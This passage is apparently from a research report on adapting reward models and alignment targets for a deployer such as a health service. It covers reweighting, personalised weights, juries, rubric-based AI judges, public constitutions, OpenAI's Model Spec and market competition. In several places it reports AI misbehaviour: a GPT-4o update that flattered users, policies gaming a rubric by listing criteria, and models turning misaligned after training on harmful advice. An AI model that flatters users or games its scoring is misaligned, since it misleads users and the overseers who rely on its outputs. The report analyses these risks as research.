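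Training the policy directly may be less fragile. After DPO on the same harmful pairs, Llama 3.1 8B assigned the harmful answer the higher probability in 67% of test pairs, up from 25%, while the reward model scored it higher in 88%. None of the 800 answers the DPO-trained models gave to eight open-ended questions was misaligned. Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy on the damaged reward model, so it is unknown how much of the damage would reach users.

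A more cautious design leaves the original reward model alone and adds a second score, trained on the service's own labels:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{general}}(x,y)+\lambda\,r_{\text{own}}(x,y).$$

The service can raise $\lambda$ until agreement with clinicians stops improving, or set it to zero to restore the original function. But the new score can outweigh the old one. OpenAI believes this happened when it added thumbs-up data to GPT-4o's training. So the service should repeat its safety tests at the value of $\lambda$ it plans to use.

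### Reweighting separate attributes

Some reward models, such as ArmoRM, predict separate ratings and combine them, so a deployer can change the combination without retraining the network. Suppose answer X scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.3 on caution, while answer Y scores 0.6 and 0.7. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and caution 0.3, X has the higher combined score, 0.65 to 0.63. With equal weights, Y has the higher score, 0.65 to 0.55. Y ranks above X whenever caution's weight is more than one third.

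The deployer can choose the weights by hand or fit them to its group's choices with

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\big(a_j(y_1)-a_j(y_2)\big)\Big),$$

where $a_j$ is an answer's rating on attribute $j$. This involves only one number per attribute, so a few hundred labelled pairs can be enough if the answers differ on the attributes that matter. Anyone can read the result as an exchange rate, for example how much helpfulness the service will give up for more caution.

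The weights work as intended only if the ratings have similar spreads. If helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 1 but caution ratings only from 0.4 to 0.6, equal weights give helpfulness about five times as much influence. Changing a rating's weight also doesn't change what its original annotators measured. ArmoRM's safety rating came from a dataset about dangerous requests, so raising its weight would probably do little for questions about ibuprofen. If none of the ratings measures caution, no weighting can produce it.

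Such a model can also be less accurate. ArmoRM scores 66.5 on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1 for the best version of Skywork-Reward-V2, though the gap is partly due to ArmoRM's age.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model that produces separate scores without needing separate ratings from annotators. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity inside a Llama 3 model into tens of thousands of features, then trained a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of the active features. GPT-4o described the features from examples. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above a conventional, previous-generation Skywork reward model.

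The researchers then multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for the correct answers to safety prompts, while the distribution of all other scores hardly moved. That distribution combined the unsafe answers to the same prompts with answers about mathematics and facts, so it might not have shown whether some unsafe answers also gained. A deployer that adjusts a feature should compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count how often the adjustment changes which one scores higher.

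### Scores for individual people

A single set of weights still treats the target group as one person. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give each person a separate set. Their reward model outputs several scores, $R_1$ to $R_B$, and person $i$'s score for an answer is

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}w_{i,b}\,R_b(x,y),\qquad w_{i,b}\ge 0,\quad \sum_b w_{i,b}=1.$$

The developer fits the shared functions and each person's weights together, using data that identifies who made each choice. Nobody decides in advance what the functions should measure. For a new person, the developer keeps the functions fixed and fits only that person's weights, which takes far fewer labels than training a reward model.

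On PRISM, the method predicted new participants' choices with 71% accuracy from about four labels each. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices reached 61%, and two other personalised methods scored slightly below 61%. The gain is surprisingly large for four labels. In the same paper's test on summaries of Reddit posts, 50 labels per new person raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 66.7%. Movva and colleagues' personal weights for prose also brought only a small improvement. A deployer should expect a gain closer to these smaller ones until its own test shows otherwise.

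A deployer can also treat its whole target group as one "person" and fit a single set of weights to all the clinicians' labels. This takes little work, but it can only recombine preferences that the shared functions already capture. If the original participants rarely disagreed about medical caution, perhaps none of the functions measures it. If the weights must also be zero or more, they can't represent a dislike of something that every function rewards.

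Personal scores bring a risk of flattery. If a user tends to choose answers that agree with them, the fitted weights will reward agreement. A service can reduce this risk by personalising only traits such as length and format, and scoring accuracy and caution the same way for everyone. Separating the two is easy with named attributes but hard with LoRe, whose functions have no names.

### A jury of reward models

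*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) selects answers by a vote among personal reward models, each representing one juror. The language model writes a varied set of answers, the reward models rank them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. The deployer chooses the jurors and the voting rule, and could, for example, make half the jury pharmacists.

Freedman's main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes. Adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result, so this rule avoids the problem that paraphrases cause for Borda count.

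The experiment used simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and Freedman set their weights on six moral values by hand. Juries of 30 voted on answers to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. With a mixed jury, they agreed on only one of the three questions. On the marriage question, the answer that mixed juries chose most often under instant-runoff voting won in only 41% of 200 random draws of jurors. A deployer whose target group is divided should therefore check how often a different jury would have chosen another answer.

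The design also makes updating cheap. At each interval, the deployer collects a few choices from new people, fits their weights and retires the oldest jurors. If the population's preferences move by at most $\delta$ per interval and jurors serve for $\omega$ intervals, out-of-date jurors add at most

$$\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

to the error in representing current preferences. With six intervals, that is $2.5\,\delta$. Shorter terms reduce this error but leave fewer jurors, so chance has more influence on who is represented.

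Freedman suggests that a varied jury may resist reward hacking because an answer has to satisfy many reward models at once. The paper doesn't test this, and it may not hold, because all the jurors combine the same few functions. An error in one function can shift many votes in the same direction.

### Protecting the worst-served group

A deployer with several groups of users may want to ensure that none does badly. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and then tunes the policy for whichever group currently gets the lowest value:

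$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}.$$

The method works poorly when one group supplies few labels. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) tested it on film reviews with two simulated groups and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. The paper's alternative, which resembles LoRe, learns features from everyone's labels and separate weights for each group. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, the alternative raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a policy trained on the true preferences. In a mathematics test, the alternative helped when the minority supplied 10% or less, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%.

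The 20% figure isn't a general threshold, because the error bound that Mukherjee and colleagues give for MaxMin-RLHF depends on the number of labels from a group, not its share of the total. A deployer can therefore fix much of the problem by collecting more labels from the smaller group.

Comparing scores between groups is a deeper problem. Suppose clinicians' reward model gives a cautious answer 1 and a brief one 0, and patients' reward model gives them 0 and 1. Ignoring the KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the worst-off group's average score gives each answer half the time. Now add 5 to all the patients' scores. The predicted choices stay the same, but clinicians are now always the worst-off group, so the policy always gives the cautious answer. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone don't determine this constant, and they restrict the form of the reward to fix it.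 A deployer could instead measure each group's score as its gain over the average score for the reference model's answers, but would still have to decide whether one point means as much to patients as to clinicians.

### An AI judge with criteria from the target group

A deployer can ask people what they want and give the resulting list to an AI judge, instead of fitting numbers to choices. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *CoVal*, with about 1,000 participants from 19 countries. For each of up to 20 prompts, participants ranked four answers and then rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate their own criteria. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, people wanted evidence from real pilots and arguments on both sides.

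After cleaning, the full dataset has 986 prompts and about 15 criteria for each. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. In the full version, a criterion that an answer satisfies adds

$$\bar a\,n^{1/4}$$

to its score, where $\bar a$ is the average rating and $n$ the number of people who rated it. Participants never saw each other's written criteria, so each of those has one rater. If that person rated it 10, it adds 10 points, as much as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average. A deployer copying the method should show the written criteria to other people before giving them so much weight.

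Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of individual choices. The scores put about 75% of answer pairs in the same order as the group's average ranking. Scores based on four criteria did as well as scores based on the full list.

That 75% may be too high an estimate for other uses. On the original four answers, the scores matched the group's order on only about 60% of pairs, even though the same people had supplied both the criteria and the rankings. In the later test, two of the three answers were rewrites of the third, and one rewrite followed the criteria, so the answers probably differed less in ways the criteria don't cover. A deployer's model writes answers that differ in many ways, so the 60% figure may be a better guide.

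If clinicians object to a decision, the service can find the criterion responsible, remove it and see which rankings change. However, a policy trained on the scores might learn to mention every item on the list without improving the answer, a problem Hitzig and colleagues warn about. The language models that merged and filtered the criteria may also have introduced their own leanings, and the short version of the list tends to reflect the dominant views among participants.

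Adding labelled examples to a judge's prompt can raise or lower its accuracy. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) tested two small open models on RewardBench. Eight examples raised one model's accuracy from 72.0% to 74.6% but lowered the other's from 57.9% to 50.7%. The paper's own method averages the model's internal activity over up to 130 labelled examples and inserts those averages when the model judges a new answer. With it, the two models reached 77.2% and 68.8%, respectively, without any change to their weights. The method needs access to the model's internals, which an API normally doesn't provide.

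### Options for API customers

A customer that rents a model can't change the scoring function used to train it, but can influence its answers in other ways. The simplest is a system prompt, which the health service could use to tell the model to ask about kidney disease, pregnancy and blood thinners before advising on painkillers. Specific instructions will probably work better than asking the model to answer "as a clinician would", because describing a group to a reward model did not reliably bring its scores closer to that group's views.

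The service can test a system prompt by having clinicians make blind comparisons of answers written with and without it. With one judgement on each of 200 prompts, the answers written with the system prompt must win about 57% of comparisons for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Long conversations need a separate test, because a model may follow an instruction in its first reply but stop following it later.

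Best-of-n lets the customer use its own scoring function, including any of the modified ones above. It works well with a system prompt, because it can only select a good answer if the model writes one, and the prompt can make good answers more common. If 5% of answers are suitably cautious, four samples will include at least one 19% of the time. If a system prompt raises the share to 30%, the chance rises to 76%. The customer pays for all four answers on every request, and the user may wait longer.

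Some providers also offer fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads example answers or preference pairs and receives access to a changed model. The customer could, for example, train the model on earlier best-of-n winners so that it produces similar answers without a separate selection step. But the customer may have little control over how much fine-tuning changes the model, and can check the result only by reading answers. The customer may also have to repeat the fine-tuning when the provider retires the original model.

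The training data need as much care as they would for a reward model. When Puri and Prakash trained language models to imitate harmful advice in one field, between 1.2% and 8% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Ordinary customer data should be much less dangerous, but the customer should still test the model on subjects the data don't cover.

### Comparing costs and checks

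| Method | Main cost | Access needed | What the deployer can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Roughly 1,000 to 3,000 labelled pairs | Reward model's weights | Scores on test pairs |
| Reweighting attributes | A few hundred labelled pairs | Separate ratings | Each rating and weight |
| Personal weights or a jury | A few to 50 labels per person, plus a large shared dataset | Reward model's weights | Each person's ranking and, for a jury, the voting rule |
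| MaxMin-RLHF | Enough labels from every group | Control of the policy's training | Each group's estimated average score |
| AI judge with a rubric | People's time to write and rate criteria | An API | The verdict on each criterion |
| System prompt | Writing and testing | An API | The instructions and the answers |
| Best-of-n | Several answers per request | An API and a scoring function | Every rejected answer and its score |
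| Fine-tuning service | Examples or pairs, plus the provider's fees | An API | Answers only |

The label counts are rough, since they come from different tasks and few of the studies used a deployer's real users.

Every method that uses labels can fit the people who supplied them too closely. Suppose clinicians in general are evenly divided on whether to add a warning. If the service picks ten at random, there is a 17% chance that at least seven will favour it, and the service would then train a preference that the profession doesn't share. With 48 clinicians, the chance that at least 70% favour it is about 0.3%. Testing the function on held-back pairs won't reveal this problem if the same ten people labelled them. The service needs to hold back people as well, for example by fitting the function to 36 clinicians' labels and testing it on labels from the other 12.

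The health service could sensibly start by revising the rubric, because clinicians can read the cases where the judge was wrong and say which criterion was missing. If the remaining errors concern something clinicians recognise but can't put into words, such as an alarming tone, a small reward model trained on their labels can supply an extra score. The service should save each earlier version of the scoring function and run it on the same new prompts as the current one, to see which answers a change affected and undo the change if it made answers worse that it shouldn't have.

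## Preferences, values and who may set the target

Suppose the health service revises its rubric until the scoring function agrees with clinicians as often as clinicians agree with each other. This closes the measured gap in agreement, but the measure takes the clinicians' labels as given, and a label can record several kinds of judgement.

A pharmacist's choice between the two answers to the ibuprofen question depends on what the service asks the pharmacist to judge. One answer is a brief yes, and the other is a cautious reply that includes questions about blood thinners and other risks.

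| Question to the pharmacist | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer would you rather read? | Brief | It is quick, and the pharmacist already knows the warnings |
| Which is better under our guidelines? | Cautious | The guidelines reward completeness |
| Which fits your own values, on reflection? | Brief | The pharmacist believes in trusting adults to read a packet |
| Which should a service like this one give? | Cautious | The service can't see the patient, who may be taking blood thinners |

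The pharmacist is consistent, but a preference dataset would record only which answer won. A reward model trained on personal taste could do well on test labels that also record taste, and still favour answers that the same people think a health service shouldn't give. The service therefore has to choose whether to ask people which answer they like or which answer it should give, and use the same question to collect both training and test labels.

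### Preferences or norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an assistant should be aligned with norms suited to its role instead of with anyone's preferences. A preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reason, so it is a poor guide to cases nobody has compared. For example, the pharmacist's choice of the brief answer doesn't show whether they would want a brief reply about chest pain.

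People also construct their preferences from reasons and values, and revise them as they learn or their circumstances change. Some options are good in such different ways that a person can't rank them. When someone's wishes conflict over time, an assistant needs a standard beyond those wishes for deciding which to serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose basing it on the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what a person wants, helps them understand a hard choice without making it for them, and refuses to harm others on their behalf.

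The paper adds that much preference training already works this way. An annotator judging which answer is more helpful or less harmful is applying a standard, so the label is evidence about that standard. This describes InstructGPT's annotators, who followed guidelines, much better than LMArena's voters, who choose whichever answer they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward models for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value against another, such as planning a trip.

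The best defence of preferences is that they are the least paternalistic evidence available. A choice between two answers comes directly from the user, whereas if someone writes down what a good assistant does, that person's view can override the user's. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recognises part of this problem, noting that working out what people would want if they were rational and informed means applying a "corrective lens" to what they choose. But Gabriel also gives reasons not to treat choices as final. People sometimes choose things that harm them, some preferences are malicious or concern how other people live, and people who have had few opportunities often learn to want little.

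Both sides can use the same labels, so a deployer only has to take a side when users prefer an answer that the role rules out. It could follow users' choices on matters that affect only them and that they can judge immediately, such as length, and set an explicit norm for matters such as drug interactions. The boundary is hard to draw even for tone, which looks like a matter of taste, because users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the GPT-4o update that flattered them.

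### Five candidates for authority

Whoever writes the norm needs a justification for doing so. The developer already has the power to write it, and can see risks that no single conversation reveals. For example, helping with one persuasive political message may be harmless, but giving the same help millions of times could distort an election. However, the people affected by a developer's choices did not appoint it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even developers with a public-spirited mission need to raise capital.

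A deployer usually knows its users and purpose better, and it may answer to a regulator for advice given in its name. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats differences between organisations as a kind of pluralism, in which a model faithfully adopts the policy of the organisation directing it. The main objection is conflict of interest. For example, a drug manufacturer could sponsor a diagnostic model that steers doctors towards its own products. It is also difficult to check whether a model has adopted a policy. In one of the paper's domains, models that differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's decision process reached similarly accurate decisions. The health service has measured its gap by agreement on answers, which could hide such a difference.

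Users have a strong claim to set the target for advice that affects only themselves, because they live with the results. Their claim is much weaker when they want help to harm someone else, and a single conversation often doesn't show who else an answer will affect.

A model may harm people who have never used it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. The copyright holders have a reasonable complaint, and the paper suggests that they might deserve a veto. It also suggests giving more weight to the annotators most exposed to a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. It is hard to decide whose complaints should count. Helping one bakery write a good business plan may hurt the bakery across the road, so a veto for everyone affected would rule out much useful help.

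The public includes all these people, and the default behaviour of a widely used model works somewhat like a public rule, so there is good reason to consult the public. But a majority can be careless about a minority's interests or know little about blood thinners. There is also more than one public. Gabriel argues that widespread support within one society can't justify using AI for oppression, and that whoever governs a territory doesn't automatically have the right to decide how people there use AI.

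Each candidate has a better claim to some decisions than to others. The health service's clinicians, for example, are well placed to decide what to ask about ibuprofen, but they have no special authority over how bluntly to answer a patient.

### Fair procedures when people disagree

Gabriel argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. Even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles.

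One approach is to look for existing agreement, most plausibly on human rights, which people support for different reasons in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Rights can rule out some answers, but they help little in choosing between a warm and a blunt reply to someone panicking about a presentation. A review of 84 AI ethics documents found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Africa and South and Central America were underrepresented.

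Another approach is to consider what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would be, which the philosopher John Rawls called choosing behind a "veil of ignorance". Someone who might turn out to be the patient on blood thinners would probably accept some unnecessary warnings for everyone else. This discourages people from favouring themselves, but they can still disagree about what they would choose, and nobody has actually consented to the result.

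The remaining approach is to combine people's views by voting or discussion. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Halpern and colleagues similarly describe alignment as partly a problem of finding fair principles for including people's different values. However, reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes, so someone must first choose the rule, the voters and the options. Gabriel doubts that social choice can settle whose views count.

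Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer that the people with a stake in each kind of system negotiate standards for it. These people can agree on standards without sharing goals, just as drivers follow the same rules of the road to different destinations. If they can't agree and the system has little effect on outsiders, each party can use its own standards. If it does affect outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fall back on standards that people would hypothetically accept, or hope that the parties will at least negotiate minimum safety rules. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because agreement matters most when a system affects outsiders.

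### Three kinds of pluralism

A fair procedure doesn't have to produce one answer for everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced three ways for a model to reflect disagreement, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of reasonable positions, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions or keeping current access. The name comes from the "Overton window" of acceptable opinion.
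- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully adopting a specified perspective, for example one that puts access for people with limited mobility first.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each position as often as a population holds it, such as 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

Overton pluralism suits public controversies, but someone has to decide which positions are reasonable, and the *Roadmap* warns that choosing them badly can create false balance. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but usually wrong for advice. If 20% of clinicians would skip the question about blood thinners, skipping it for a random 20% of patients would be a poor way to respect the clinicians' disagreement.

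Most deployers probably want steerable pluralism, since a counselling service and a firm that coaches trial lawyers need different defaults from the same model. Ordinary training may make this harder. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current instruction tuning made models worse at adapting to subjective judgements and at matching a population's answers. Pretrained models did better at both but followed instructions poorly. Another training method, Spectrum Tuning, improved both instruction-following and several forms of pluralism, so improving one need not worsen the other.

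A deployer also has to specify whose disagreement the model should reflect. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% overall, though it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. None of the 29 studies that met the strictest criteria in their review tested Overton pluralism separately by country or subgroup.

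### Two attempts to ask the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from the American public. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but couldn't balance the sample by race. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

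Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and propose their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by the constitution that Anthropic already used to train its Claude models. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275. For example, they rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so.

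Polis sorted the voters into two groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_g P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

A statement that 85% of each group supports scores about 0.72, almost exactly at the cut-off. A statement with 95% support in one group and 70% in the other scores 0.67 and fails, although over 82% of all voters agree with it if the groups are the same size. The rule protects a group from being outvoted, but it also excludes principles that matter a lot to one group and little to the other. The researchers set the cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

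They then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions of BBQ, the stereotype test that Elle also used on reward models. The two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to recast the issue positively instead of refusing to answer. The experiment shows that a developer can use public principles without making a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution.

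OpenAI started instead from its own Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. As in CoVal, participants ranked four answers to each prompt. They did not review the Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

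The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. As OpenAI acknowledges, that model had already been trained with human preference data, which could have brought its rankings closer to the participants' regardless of the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and every participant had to read English.

OpenAI turned disagreements into proposed changes using both a reasoning model and a researcher who read the responses. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. Some of the adopted changes clarified the Spec's existing intent. Changes to the Spec's highest-level rules were the least likely to be adopted.

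OpenAI was cautious because it thought participants had judged individual answers without considering wider risks. Someone who approves of a political message may not have thought about large-scale targeted persuasion, and someone who approves of erotica may not have considered children's safety or emotional reliance. These are fair concerns, but OpenAI could have put them to participants and asked again. It also didn't check its final proposals with them, so the public advised and the company decided.

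### How a specification divides authority

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. OpenAI uses "developer" for a customer building on its models, which this report calls a deployer. For the health service, the layers would work roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | OpenAI | Refuse to help make a bomb |
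| Deployer's instructions | The health service, within the hard rules | Ask about blood thinners before advising on painkillers |
| Defaults on truthfulness and objectivity | The service or a user, by explicit instruction | Don't change a factual position to please someone |
| Defaults on tone and style | The service or a user, even by implication | Reply briefly to someone who writes briefly |

A user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to insult them for fun, but no user or deployer can override a hard rule. OpenAI says it does not intend to optimise answers for revenue or for time on its platform that doesn't benefit the user.

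The Spec gives people outside the conversation no layer of their own. Hard rules protect them from some serious harms, but a model following the Spec should help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking for an ethical justification. OpenAI argues that if the model followed only the instructions it considered good for society, the company would become a judge of morality on a very broad scale. This is a good argument for having few hard rules, but it doesn't make the company neutral, because choosing the hard rules and the defaults is also a moral judgement. Outsiders can comment on the Spec, any OpenAI employee can propose changes, and staff from across the company approve the final version.

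A specification also describes intended behaviour, which a model may not follow. OpenAI says that training can lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it. A deployer can use the Spec to find out which decisions it may make, but it still has to test whether the model respects them.

### Whether competition would serve varied users

Perhaps nobody needs to set a common target, because users who dislike one provider's values can switch to another. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, work out when switching would succeed. In their model, providers first commit to how their AI systems will converse. Each user then picks the provider whose system is most useful to them and decides what to do. Providers care about what users do, not directly about users' welfare.

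The main condition, Weak Market Alignment, has two parts. Each provider's overall interest must be roughly a sum of separate interests in each user's actions. Each user's own interest must be roughly a mix of what the providers want that user to do:

$$u_i(a_i,y)\approx c_i+\sum_j w_{j,i}\,F_{j,i}(a_i,y),\qquad w_{j,i}\ge 0.$$

Here $u_i$ is how good action $a_i$ is for user $i$ when the facts are $y$, $F_{j,i}$ is how much provider $j$ likes that action, $w_{j,i}$ is a weight and $c_i$ is a constant. No single provider has to share the user's interests. If providers can also treat each user differently, every stable outcome gives each user nearly as much as a perfectly aligned provider could using only information that the providers share. This is because if a user were doing badly, at least one provider would gain by offering that user something better.

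The guarantee can fail if everyone gets the same model. Suppose one of 20 treatments is right for two patients, and two providers know which. The right treatment is worth 1 to a patient, doing nothing is worth 0.1, and a wrong treatment is worth 0. A guess is worth 0.05 on average, so an uninformed patient does nothing. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if patient A gets the right treatment and 2/3 if patient B does nothing. Provider 2's gains are the same with the patients swapped. Each provider therefore gains 1/3 if both patients learn the right treatment and 2/3 if neither does, so both providers stay silent and each patient gets 0.1 instead of 1. With personalised models, provider 1 could inform patient A alone, and provider 2 could inform patient B.

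Collina and colleagues tested the condition on Pew survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Mixtures of several models' answers matched each group's opinions better than the best single model did. Adding models improved the fit, but it remained uneven, and in the comparison by political ideology it was worst for very conservative respondents. This is only indirect evidence about a real market. The researchers treated the probability that a model gives an answer as a measure of how much its provider wants users to choose that answer, but a company's commercial interests may be quite different. They also measured average errors, while the theorem depends on the worst case.

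The theory also assumes that users can tell which model serves them best. If people prefer flattery when they compare models, competition will reward flattery. At best, competition satisfies the preferences people act on, which may differ from the values they hold on reflection. The theory leaves out third parties, because it assumes that each user's benefit depends only on that user's own action. And many people don't choose their model. A patient who writes to the health service gets whichever model the service has picked, so providers compete to please the service, and the patient's interests count only as far as the service represents them.
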